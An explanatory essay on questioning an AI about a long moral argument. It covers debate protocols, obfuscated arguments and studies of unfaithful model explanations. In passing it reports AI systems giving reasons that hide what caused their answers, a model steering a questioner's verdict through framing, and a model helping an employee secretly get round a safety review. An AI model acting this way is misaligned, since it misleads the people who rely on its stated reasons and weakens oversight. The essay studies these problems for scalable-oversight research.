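# Questioning an AI about its moral reasoning: what dialogue can and cannot convey

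## Questioning an AI about a moral argument, and what it means to understand one

Questioning an AI about its moral reasoning is a proposed way for people to judge a moral conclusion that the AI has reached by a long argument. Most people will not have followed the argument, and many could not. They still have to accept or reject the conclusion, because it bears on laws, public spending or how they should live. In the proposed method, drill-down, a citizen picks any step and asks the AI what supports it, then asks what supports that, and continues until she is satisfied or loses patience. The rival method is a fixed summary, a short text that gives the conclusion and the main reasons. It is the same for every reader and cannot answer questions.

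Suppose an AI concludes that public budgets should weigh the welfare of people born in 2200 equally with that of people alive now. A voter who hears only the conclusion can accept or reject it because it came from an AI, but neither response has much to do with whether it is true. The hope is that drill-down will let her judge the reasons for the conclusion without formal training in philosophy.

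### Why some writers expect this problem

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity, once it is safe from extinction, should take time to think before doing anything as drastic as settling other star systems. He called this period the Long Reflection. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog and was a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, thinks AI could greatly shorten it. In *For A Deep Reflection* he suggests that reflection with AI help might make more progress in a few years than humans could in a thousand. He also expects many of the best things to do to be weird and counterintuitive. If he is right about both, strange moral conclusions will arrive quickly, from arguments that no human made.

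In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AIs, after checking that the AIs have no hidden aims and hold stable values. Part of his case is that he expects people would not believe an AI's answers to hard moral questions, or would not care, if the answers clashed with what they already thought. He grants that talking things over with an AI would probably have rid past societies of some of their worst moral errors, but thinks many would have remained. He compares keeping a human veto to letting a rank amateur overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. The analogy assumes that the AI is better than people at moral reasoning, and ethics has no clear test of that, as winning games is for chess. He calls his prediction about how people would react a guess, and experiments can test it.

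In the sequel, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog estimates a chance of about 60% that AIs could, in principle, get the important moral questions right. His main worry is that nobody can verify a philosophical answer the way one verifies a forecast. One remedy he proposes is for human philosophers to grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, then for the improved AIs to grade the next generation, and so on. This works only if people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Drill-down makes the same assumption about bus drivers and accountants as well as professors.

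Many people dispute this picture. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) rejects the idea that time to think is the main thing humans lack, and doubts that things will turn out fine if well-meaning AIs help us think more or do the thinking for us. One human flaw he lists is that plausible-sounding philosophical arguments easily lead people astray, which is a concern for any scheme in which an AI supplies such arguments on demand. Ord replied in the comments that he had pictured the Long Reflection as coming before superintelligent AI, and ideally lasting thousands of years. Stefan Torges, writing for Forethought in November 2026, objected that AI can speed up learning but cannot speed up "becoming". A reader of the handoff essay asked on Forethought's site how anyone could trust the moral reasoning of something that has no body and does not risk extinction.

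Drill-down can begin before these questions are answered. An AI does not have to be wiser than most people to produce a moral argument they cannot follow, because the argument only has to be long enough. Bentham's Bulldog ranks the quality of current models' reasoning below that of doctoral students in philosophy and above that of most undergraduates, and the Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* rates the models as probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human. Both judgments are impressions from using the models, but they are enough reason to treat the problem as a current one.

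### An argument about people born in 2200

Weighing welfare equally means that a year of painful illness counts the same whether the sufferer is alive now or born in 2200. It does not mean that a pound in 2200 counts the same as a pound today.

Budget offices commonly discount future costs and benefits by a few per cent a year. At a rate *r*, something *t* years away gets a weight of 1/(1 + *r*)^*t*. If an office discounted welfare itself at 3%, a year of illness in 2200 would count for about 1/171 as much as the same year of illness in 2026. Even at 1%, it would count for less than a fifth as much. If a government adopted the AI's conclusion, it could therefore change how a lot of public money is spent.

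Here is the top of the AI's argument as an argument tree, with the conclusion first and the reasons for each claim beneath it. The labels show which steps concern what is the case and which concern what matters or what someone ought to do.

Conclusion: public budgets should weigh the welfare of people born in 2200 equally with that of people alive now. (moral)

- 1. The date of a person's birth does not in itself make her welfare matter less. (moral)
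  - 1a. People born in 2200 will suffer and enjoy life much as people do now. (factual)
  - 1b. Equal amounts of suffering matter equally unless some morally relevant difference separates them, and a date is not such a difference. (moral)
- 2. Today's budgets change how well people born in 2200 will live. (factual)
  - 2a. Some of what governments fund or neglect now, such as waste stores and cuts in emissions, has effects that last beyond 2200. (factual)
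  - 2b. Analysts can estimate some of these effects well enough to compare them with effects on the living. (factual)
- 3. A government should count the welfare of everyone its budget affects, at full weight. (moral)
  - 3a. Governments owe full consideration to people who have no vote, such as young children. (moral)
  - 3b. A government's special duties to living citizens oblige it to keep particular promises to them, such as pensions. They do not license it to count other people's welfare for less. (moral)
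- 4. The good reasons for discounting the future leave the weight on welfare alone. (moral)
  - 4a. People in 2200 will probably be richer, so a given sum of money will do less for each of them. (factual)
  - 4b. Forecasts about 2200 are uncertain, which makes any particular benefit less likely to arrive. (factual)

The labels matter because the two kinds of step call for different checks. A sceptic can ask an engineer to check 2a, but there is no equivalent expert for 1b or 3b. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, observes more generally in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that ethics never gets empirical feedback, and that even where a consensus forms, whether it is right is a separate question.

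### The summary and the session

A fixed summary of this argument might be: "A person's date of birth does not change how much her welfare matters. What governments spend today will affect people born in 2200, and governments should answer for everyone they affect. Budgets should therefore give those people's welfare equal weight." This takes fifteen seconds to read and is a fair account of the top level of the argument. But it leaves out step 4, so a reader who has heard that economists discount the future will probably think the AI forgot about discounting.

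A voter called Marta is given the same argument and can ask the AI about it. She starts with discounting, and asks whether money next century isn't worth less. The AI agrees about money and gives her 4a and 4b. Richer people gain less from each pound, and uncertain benefits may never arrive, so an analyst should enter a smaller or less likely benefit. The analyst has no reason to also treat the person as less important. Marta accepts this and moves to step 3. She says that everyone the budget affects would include people abroad, and asks whether the AI thinks her government should count foreigners at full weight too.

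The AI concedes that step 3, as it stands, implies exactly that. It offers a narrower version, in which a government counts its own people fully, both present and future. Marta asks why a government that may favour its own people over foreigners may not also favour the living over the unborn. The AI answers that people born in her country in 2200 will belong to the same political community, live under its laws and pay its debts. She asks why that is what counts. The AI has no further argument and can offer only a comparison. A newborn has contributed nothing either, and nobody thinks a government may discount her.

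Marta has found that the argument rests on a judgement about whether unborn compatriots are more like children or more like foreigners. She may decide either way, but she knows what she is deciding, which she would not have learned from the summary.

That conversation shows drill-down at its best, but it is invented, and a real Marta might never think of foreigners. She might also accept every step she checks while the argument as a whole contains an error. And because the AI composes each answer as it goes, it has room to steer her. Carlsmith worries that an advanced AI consulting people on hard questions may be able to tell that presenting the matter one way will get answer A and another way answer B. In that case, there is no neutral way to explain it. An AI can slant a fixed summary too, but critics can all criticize the same text in public, whereas only Marta reads her session.

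### What understanding requires

Marta's session should be judged by whether she understands the moral argument, not by whether she ends up agreeing with it. In *Moral Testimony* (2013), the philosopher Alison Hills holds that understanding why a moral claim is true means grasping the reasons for it, which she describes as a set of abilities. A person who understands can follow someone else's explanation and explain the claim in her own words. She can draw the conclusion from the reasons and supply the right reasons for the conclusion. She can also do both for a similar but not identical case.

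Handling new cases is the demanding part of understanding an argument. Suppose a region plans to bury toxic waste in a vault that will start to leak around 2300. The AI's argument implies that officials should count the resulting sickness in full, adjusting only for the chance that it never happens. Now suppose a government wants to set aside money to give everyone born in 2200 a bonus of £1,000. The argument lets officials give this money less weight than the same sum paid out today, because the recipients will probably be richer (step 4a). Someone who has only memorised "future people count equally" would judge the vault correctly but would mistakenly give the bonus full weight.

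Hills compares these abilities to know-how. Just as people don't learn to swim by hearing a description of it, they don't usually come to understand a moral truth by being told it. They have to develop the abilities through practice. This favours drill-down over a summary, because Marta gets practice at finding gaps in an argument. But the advantage is smaller than it first seems, because she could listen to forty good answers without having to explain anything herself.

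Kenneth Boyd is more hopeful about testimony. In *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, he argues that it can be a source of moral understanding when it is cooperative, meaning that the hearer's own background knowledge and thinking contribute significantly. If he is right, a good explanation might be enough for a listener who is already thinking along with it. Either way, a lot depends on what the listener does with the answers, which can't be determined from a transcript just because the answers in it are good.

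Hills contrasts working out a moral question for oneself with deference, in which a person's moral judgement rests purely on someone else's. She thinks deference is sometimes appropriate. In a case she borrows from the philosopher Karen Jones, Peter sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at spotting it, so he may do well to take women's word that a particular man is sexist. But she thinks deference usually falls short of the ideal, partly because it leaves a person unable to judge the next case alone. A person who defers also may not be acting for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody told him it was right has done the right thing without seeing what makes it right.

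### Telling the outcomes apart

Four voters who hear the AI's argument about 2200 show how agreement, lasting belief, deference and understanding come apart.

Ines rates her agreement at 2 out of 7 before her session and 6 after it. The AI is courteous and quick, and she cannot think of a reply. Three weeks later her rating is back at 2, and she cannot remember what persuaded her.

Tom also went from 2 to 6, and a year later he is still at 6. Persistence is how much of a shift in belief remains when researchers ask again after days, weeks or months, and Tom's is complete. But he has very little idea why his new belief might be true. He remembers a phrase about not robbing our grandchildren, and when asked about the £1,000 bonus, he insists that the money must count in full because future people are equal.

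Priya skipped the AI's reasons. She has read that it does extremely well on questions whose answers people can check, and she sees no point in second-guessing it. One plan in *Can AI do philosophy?* would give her better grounds for trusting it. The plan, which Bentham's Bulldog credits to Carl Shulman, is to build several AIs that reason in different ways, see which does best on verifiable questions, then trust that one on the unverifiable ones. If the plan worked, Priya might be quite rational, but she would still be deferring to the AI, and she would switch if it announced the opposite conclusion tomorrow.

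Daniel can explain the argument to his neighbour, including the tree. He gets the vault and the bonus right, and he can say which step the conclusion depends on most. But he rejects the argument because he thinks the unborn are more like foreigners than like children, so he does not accept step 3. His rating is still 2, and his session would count as a failure in a study that measured only agreement.

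On Hills's account, a person understands why a claim is true only if the claim is true and the person judges it to be true. Strictly, then, she would not say that Daniel understands why budgets should weigh people born in 2200 equally. But no experimenter can check whether a disputed moral conclusion is true, and requiring agreement would make it impossible to understand an argument like this one and reject it. For judging a dialogue, it makes more sense to test understanding by the abilities Hills describes and to record the person's verdict on the conclusion separately. Otherwise Tom would pass because of his 6, and Daniel would fail even though he could teach Tom the argument.

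## What checking single steps can reveal about a long argument

Marta questioned an argument of twelve steps, which she could have read in two minutes. Drill-down matters more for much longer arguments. Suppose the AI gives four reasons for its conclusion about people born in 2200, then four reasons for each of those, and so on down to a fourth level. That makes 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 steps. Suppose also that the conclusion needs every step and that exactly one is wrong. Hardly any citizen will read all 340, so it matters what people can learn from reading some of them.

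### A hundred people with ten questions each

If one of an argument's *N* steps is flawed, a citizen who checks *k* of them at random will check the flawed one with probability *k*/*N*. For ten steps out of 340 that is about 3%, so she will almost certainly miss the flaw. If *n* citizens pick their steps independently, the chance that at least one of them checks the flawed step is 1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)^*n*. For a hundred citizens checking ten steps each, this is about 95%.

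That figure holds only if everyone who checks the flawed step recognises the flaw. If a citizen recognises it only one time in ten, the chance that anyone in the hundred catches it drops to about 25%. Citizens will also object to steps that are fine. If they do so one time in twenty, their thousand checks will produce about 50 false alarms, compared with an average of 0.3 true finds.

| Citizens, ten checks each | Someone reads the flawed step | Someone recognises the flaw | Average true finds | Average false alarms |
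|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 0.3% | 0.003 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 25.8% | 2.9% | 0.03 | 5 |
| 100 | 94.9% | 25.5% | 0.3 | 50 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 94.7% | 2.9 | 500 |

Somebody then has to sort the complaints. Each one is slight evidence of a flaw, because on these numbers a citizen is twice as likely to object to the flawed step as to a sound one. But about 169 in every 170 complaints are still mistaken. The sorter therefore has to be far better at spotting flaws than the people complaining, and has to reread about 46 different steps carefully. Three times out of four, the flawed step isn't among them. A sorter that good might do better to ignore the complaints and read all 340 steps.

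Counting complaints helps if there are very many readers. With 10,000 citizens, the flawed step would receive about 29 complaints and a typical sound one about 15, so the flawed step would usually rank near the top by number of complaints. This works only if people's mistakes are scattered across the steps. A sound step that strikes three readers in ten as outrageous would receive 88 complaints, far more than the flawed one. If Bentham's Bulldog is right that many moral truths are weird, there will be many such steps.

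Real citizens also start at the top and follow whatever bothers them, rather than picking steps at random. Three quarters of the steps are on the bottom level, and someone who follows a single line of questions down, reading four reasons at each stop, sees only 4 of the 256 there. If all hundred citizens go after discounting, as Marta did, they will mostly read the same steps, and the 95% chance falls back towards 3%. An organiser could fix this by assigning steps to people, but then they would be proofreading instead of pursuing their own doubts, which was the attraction of drill-down.

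### Small doubts along a chain

A long argument can be weak even if a reader has no good reason to reject any single step. If a conclusion needs 100 independent steps, each with a 99% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 340 steps, it is about 3%. To be 90% confident that all 340 are true, a reader would need to be about 99.97% confident in each, and it is hard to think of an interesting moral claim that deserves that much confidence.

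Someone who checks one step at a time will not notice how small doubts about each step add up. She is right to accept a claim that is 99% likely, but even if she accepts 340 such claims for good reason, she could be wrong to accept that all of them are true.

The 37% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent. If all 100 steps rest on the same judgement, they may all be right or all be wrong together, and the whole chain could be 99% likely to hold. If exactly one of them is always wrong, that probability is zero. Even if the chain is 37% likely to hold, its conclusion might be more likely than that, since it might be true for some other reason.

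### Letting an opponent choose the step

Random checking is wasteful if another AI can already identify the flaw. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to use that ability. Two AIs give their answers to a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Only one can win, so each can gain by exposing the other's mistakes.

In the 340-step tree, the opponent would begin by saying which of the four top-level reasons is wrong. The defender then gives the four reasons behind it, and the opponent picks the one it thinks is wrong. By the fourth pick at the latest, they are arguing about a single step, and the judge has to rule only on that step. This is called recursive debate because the same move repeats at every level. If a strong opponent could have attacked any step, chose its best target and still lost, the steps the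 judge never saw are probably mostly sound.

The neatest example in the paper is counting prime numbers. An AI says how many primes there are below a million. Because this would be tedious to check by hand, the AI must also give the count for each half of the range. The two counts must add up to the total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too. The opponent points to a wrong half, and the AI splits that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds, they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check the addition in each round and whether that last number is prime.

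Irving and colleagues back this up with a theorem. If both AIs play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can get right answers to any question in a class called PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks evidence from one AI is limited to NP, the questions whose answers are easy to check once someone has found them. They offer the theorem as an analogy, since people are not algorithms. Their hope that debate will work in practice rests on their claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, and they say only experiments can settle whether that is true.

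The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" involved no people. A weak image classifier had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. When the pixels were random, it was right 59% of the time. When an honest AI and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 89% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit at the start, but only 74% if the liar could change its answer along the way. This matters for drill-down because the AI hasn't committed itself on anything the citizen hasn't yet asked about.

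Even when debate works perfectly, a judge can reach the correct verdict without understanding the argument. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long that is settled by checking one inference: the free functor is unique because it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and forgetful functors and left adjoints are both unique. Someone who has never heard of a functor can see that the conclusion follows. She would rule correctly, but by Hills's test she would not understand why the theorem is true. A voter who judged the argument about 2200 this way would still be deferring, though with better grounds than Priya.

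### Errors that nobody can locate

Recursive debate needs an opponent that can find the flaw. That need proved to be a serious weakness when a team at OpenAI tested debate with human debaters and judges in 2019. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the set-up in *Writeup*. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics*. One was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and another defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

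At first the dishonest debaters dodged questions, so the team wrote stricter rules. The rules dealt with the dodging but not with the next tactic, which Barnes and Christiano named the obfuscated argument in *Debate update*. A dishonest debater builds a large argument that contains an error, and neither side can find it because every step looks acceptable.

A debater can know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long. Fast tests show that it is not prime, so it must have factors, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors of a number like this. The dishonest debater claims there are none, on the grounds that there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of those two claims is false, but to say which, each time the range is split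 again, it would have to be able to factor the number. The dishonest debater can also say that the honest side's proof contains a mistake it can't locate, so the judge hears the same complaint from both sides.

They also give a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The defender picks any claim A that is as likely to be true as false, then asserts A and asserts that if A is true, F is true. Exactly one of these two assertions is false, but nobody can tell which, because nobody can settle whether A is true. The defender then does the same to each assertion, which gives four, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and each is about 99.9% likely to be true even though F is still false.

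Barnes and Christiano don't think the RSA example would fool a real judge, because the honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is easy but factoring it is hard. They found the physics arguments much harder to tell apart from honest ones.

Moral arguments are well suited to this. Step 1b in the argument about 2200 requires that two people have no morally relevant difference apart from when they were born. An AI could support this by ruling out fifty kinds of difference one at a time, such as how much the two can suffer, what their government owes them, and how far we are responsible for their troubles. Each denial sounds fair. A citizen who feels sure that there is some difference, but cannot name it, is stuck like the debater who knows that the number has factors. She may also be wrong, and neither she nor the AI can easily tell.

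Honest arguments can't always be kept short, though that would help. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, explains that the form of an argument people can check may be far too long for an AI to write out, even when the AI's own form is quite short. Barnes and Christiano saw this with human experts, whose concepts and instincts replace many steps that a lay judge needs spelled out. Two of their honest physics arguments reached around thirty steps each with less than half the tree written. At the bottom of such a tree, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

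They concluded that people should trust a large argument only if a random search would have turned up a flaw if the conclusion were wrong. This can hold because the argument is small enough to search, or because it is robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it fail. With a few hundred competent readers, the 340-step tree might be small enough, but a tree with a million steps would have to be robust.

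### An opponent who only has to doubt

A reply to the problem, called prover-estimator debate, first appeared in 2025. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version, which corrects an error in the original main theorem. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into *q* subclaims. The other AI, the estimator, only has to assign each subclaim a probability of being true, without finding the flawed one. The prover then picks a subclaim whose estimate it disputes, labels the estimate too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. This repeats until a subclaim is simple enough for a person to judge directly. Apart from a small starting reward for agreeing with the estimator's first estimate, the prover scores only by being right about whether the estimates are too high or too low.

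Suppose one of the *q* subclaims is false and neither AI has any idea which. The estimator gives each a 1/*q* probability of being false. The prover has to pick one, and will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 1/*q*. If the prover hides the flaw the same way at the next level, the estimate there is off by at most 1/*q*². With four subclaims at each of four levels, the error at the bottom falls to 1/256. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw, and the estimator can say throughout that the conclusion is false.

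But an estimator can treat a true argument the same way, by spreading a little doubt over every step. If the conclusion needs every step, these doubts add up. So the guarantee that an honest prover will win holds only if the prover can correctly answer any subclaim that comes up and the argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is some modest number.

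Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be bad, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. If the conclusion needs all *q* subclaims, ρ is *q*. When an argument is unstable, an honest estimator can still defeat a false conclusion, but a true one may be defeated too. The guarantee also holds on average over many questions, so it provides little assurance about any particular one. The estimator's workload includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten.

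Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, improve on this with a protocol that works question by question. The opponent can object that an argument is too sensitive to single errors, and if the objection is correct, the defender loses immediately. Otherwise the opponent samples a subclaim, with probability weighted by how much the conclusion depends on it. Li, Xun and colleagues compare a defender who says that two thirds of 99 papers support a claim with one who says that 50 of the 99 do. If the first defender is wrong that a majority support the claim, about a quarter of the papers it relies on must be bad, and checking a handful will probably expose one. Against the second, the opponent may have to check all 50, because a single bad paper would change the result.

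They also prove that if the protocol can get human judgements only by asking one question at a time, exposing a flaw in an argument of *d* levels takes on the order of ρ^*d* questions under any set of rules. In the 340-step tree, every claim needs all four of its reasons, so ρ is 4 and ρ^*d* is 256, the number of steps on the bottom level. If nobody knows where the flaw is, people have to read more or less everything. A four-level tree whose claims each rested on two thirds of 99 pieces of evidence would have about 96 million steps on its bottom level, but ρ^*d* would still be about 256.

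### What carries over to moral arguments

In these proofs, human judgement at the bottom of the tree is correct by definition. That is a fair simplification for a factual step like 2a, but not for a moral one like 3b, on a government's special duties. Suppose forty citizens out of a hundred reject 3b, as Daniel rejected step 3. The sorter cannot classify their complaints as real errors or false alarms without taking a side in the moral dispute. She can report that people disagree at this step, which is worth knowing but doesn't show whether the step is wrong.

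Adding readers doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. A hundred readers in a slave-owning society might all have accepted a step saying that some people are slaves by nature. Irving and colleagues raised a version of this worry themselves, noting that someone could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs and still doubt that it would correct people's mistaken moral sentiments.

Stability is also a problem. Li and colleagues advise suspicion of any argument that relies on fuzzy human judgements at each step and collapses if one of them is wrong. Much of moral philosophy seems to fit this description. Philosophers can make an argument more stable by resting a claim on many cases. For step 1b, they might ask about a leaking vault, a landmine that maims a child a century after a soldier buries it, and thirty similar cases. A few bad judgements would then not undermine the claim.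 But the cases have to be independent evidence. If one bias affects people's reactions to all of them, thirty cases provide little more evidence than one. Debate follows a single line of argument, and Irving and colleagues were unsure that this gives the right result when reasons must be weighed against each other, unless the reasons combine in some simple way, such as addition.

An argument can be flawed even if each of its steps is true, because a word can change meaning between steps. "Affect" may do this in the argument about 2200. Step 2 is true if a budget affects people born in 2200 by changing what life is like for whoever is born then. Step 3 relies on the case of young children, and a government affects a child by making that particular child better or worse off. But policies on energy or transport also change who meets whom, and therefore who is born. After seven generations, most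 of the people living under one policy would never have existed under another, so it is hard to say that the policy made them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem and disagree about how much it matters. If the argument switches between these two senses of "affect", it leaves this problem unaddressed.

A reader has to see both steps to catch the slide. If they are far apart in the 340-step tree, a citizen who checks ten steps at random has about a 1 in 1,280 chance of reading both. Among a hundred citizens, the chance that at least one reads both is 7.5%, compared with 95% for a flaw in a single step, and that reader would still have to notice the slide.

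Barnes and colleagues found that the meanings of words shifted during their physics debates, so they introduced cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of its opponent that was saved when the opponent made a statement and doesn't know how the debate continued. This is easy with an AI, but human debaters could only approximate it. Marta could do something similar by opening a new session for each step and asking what "affect" means there, but only if she already suspected that its meaning was shifting.

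The AI may also have left something out of the tree. The argument about 2200 doesn't cover how much the living may have to give up. If people born in 2200 count equally, presumably so do people born in 2201 and every year after that, and together they could outnumber the living many times over. A government that simply added up everyone's welfare might tax today's poor heavily for the sake of their descendants. A citizen could ask for the support behind all 340 steps, find every one sound, and never come across this problem. Barnes and colleagues saw dishonest debaters do much the same thing on purpose, by breaking the problem down in a misleading way and then saying only true things. Barnes and Christiano later added a question to each round, asking which answer is better given everything said so far, so that the honest debater could attack the framing itself.

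A citizen can do this without any special rules, because she can ask about more than the steps in front of her. She can ask what the AI left out, who would lose most if the government acted on the conclusion, or what a clever opponent would say. One such question can reveal something that a thousand checks of existing steps would miss, which is probably the best reason to prefer a conversation to a long document. But the answer comes from the same AI, and whatever led it to omit a consideration the first time may lead it to do so again. The claim that nothing important is missing is also as hard to check as the claim that a number has no factors in a given range.

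This is less of a problem when many people are involved. If each of a hundred citizens has a 3% chance of thinking of the missing consideration unprompted, there is again a 95% chance that somebody will. These complaints are also easier to sort, because anyone can search the tree for the point, and people can then argue in public about whether it matters. Marta's question about foreigners was one of these complaints, since no step mentioned people abroad.

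## Whether an AI's answers report the reasoning behind its conclusion

A language model writes an explanation the way it writes anything else, by continuing the text so far, so the reasons it gives need not be the ones that produced its conclusion. An explanation is faithful if it names the considerations that did produce it. Marta assumed the AI's explanations were faithful. In a drill-down session, though, the AI gives its verdict first, so it composes every reason when it already has a conclusion to defend. If those reasons aren't faithful, Marta is examining a defence of the conclusion and learning nothing about how the AI reached it.

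### Planting a cue

Nobody can observe a model's real reasons directly, so researchers change the prompt and see how the answer changes. In the best-known test, they ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue added, such as a remark suggesting that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the cue caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's explanation mentions the cue. Turpin, Michael and colleagues ran tests of this type in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models wrote fluent justifications that did not match what had caused their answers.

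In 2025 Anthropic repeated the exercise on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Its researchers planted six kinds of hint in exam questions. *Lie to Me* (2026) calls this the most comprehensive evaluation up to that point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 still routinely wrote reasoning that didn't reflect how they reached their answers.

The test is less useful on newer models than on those older ones, because newer models follow planted cues less often and so there are fewer unfaithful explanations to detect. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the vanishing signal problem. It quotes the documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where Anthropic admitted that it had no viable dedicated test of faithfulness. A model that ignores a crude hint may still be influenced by something other than a planted cue.

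*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looks for causes like that. An AI investigator picked out odd behaviour in a model's replies, edited the prompt, and collected new replies to see whether the behaviour went away. Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed two parameters. In another case, a model helped an employee secretly get round a safety review, and the investigator traced this to a line in the model's instructions telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold". Marta can't see the instructions an operator has given the AI. If a line like that had changed its verdict about 2200, she could question its stated reasons at length and still not find out.

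Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none helped another AI predict which edits would change the model's behaviour. For now, an auditor who wants to know what influenced a model's answer is better off rerunning the model with altered prompts.

Researchers can also delete a model's written reasoning one sentence at a time to see whether its conclusion changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) did this with sentiment and maths tasks, and general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus scored below 18% on how necessary the sentences were. These low scores may simply mean that other reasons still supported the conclusion after one step was removed, as they would in a stable argument. The same score would be more worrying for an argument like the one about 2200, if the AI claims to need every step.

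### Predicting the next verdict

If an explanation reports a model's real reasons, it should help people predict the model's answer to a slightly different question. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea for language models under the name counterfactual simulatability. An observer reads the model's answer and explanation, then predicts its answer to an altered question.

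The altered questions must be chosen carefully. In one of Chen and Zhong's examples, a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. Asking next whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill would be a poor test, because the observer would have to guess what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

Chen and Zhong measured how well observers predicted after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues added a comparison with predictions made without it. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

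score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, prediction accuracy rose from 72.5% to about 82%, which is about 9.5 of a possible 27.5 points, or a score of about 35%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. The predictors were AI models, but Hong and Roth (2026) also tested human users in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, and Mayne and colleagues describe that study's results as positive too.

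So the explanations carry information, but most of it doesn't seem to come from the model's knowledge of itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's own explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the average score for the GPT-5 models fell only from 36% to 32%.

The moral dataset, which contains dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit, had the lowest average score of the seven, at 6%, compared with 43% for judging whether patients have diabetes. For the Gemma 3 models, reading the explanation made the predictions worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let the car go straight on and kill four men or make it swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the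 men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

Newer models have replaced both of these, and a choice between two groups of pedestrians is very different from an argument with reasons at every level. But anyone can still use the same method: take a principle the AI has stated, apply it to a new case, and check whether the AI's verdict matches the result.

### Moral verdicts that move with the wording

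An AI's moral verdict can also change when the morally important facts stay the same. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and had an AI rewrite them while keeping the conflict the same. They gave the rewritten stories to four models from 2025 or earlier. Small edits flipped 7.5% of the verdicts, about the same share that flips when a model is given the same story twice. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%.

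Asking for the explanation before the verdict, rather than after, flipped 22.8% of verdicts on the original stories. If the same considerations produced both the reasons and the verdict, their order shouldn't matter much. Some of these flips are random, but probably not most.

The reasons a model gives can change along with its verdict. In one story, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice to drink tea when caffeine gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models blamed nobody. In another version, he ends by saying that he doesn't think he did anything wrong, and three of the four blamed him. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called him paternalistic, and DeepSeek's model wrote that he should have respected her autonomy. Both criticisms are reasonable, but they apply equally well to the first version.

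Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked three small open models to reason within a single ethical theory and found contradictions in up to 78% of the comparisons for some scenarios. Larger models may do better. Kasat and colleagues graded the moral reasoning of 13 models on a six-stage scale from developmental psychology and found that the level of a model's stated reasons mostly matched the level of its choice. A few models, including Llama 4 Scout, gave higher-level reasons for more conventional choices.

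The level also barely changed from one dilemma to the next. Kasat and colleagues take this as a sign that training has taught models to sound like mature moral reasoners. They may be right, but a model that reasons consistently could produce the same pattern.

### When the questioner pushes back

A citizen who keeps questioning an AI's reasoning will often object to it, so it matters how models respond to objections. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) had eight models answer 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then showed them arguments for other positions. The models moved 30% to 50% of the way towards a position one or two points away, but only 7% to 24% of the way towards one at least four points away. So a questioner may move a model further with a series of modest objections than with one large one. However, the experiment measured verdicts, not justifications, and changing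 position in response to an argument can be reasonable.

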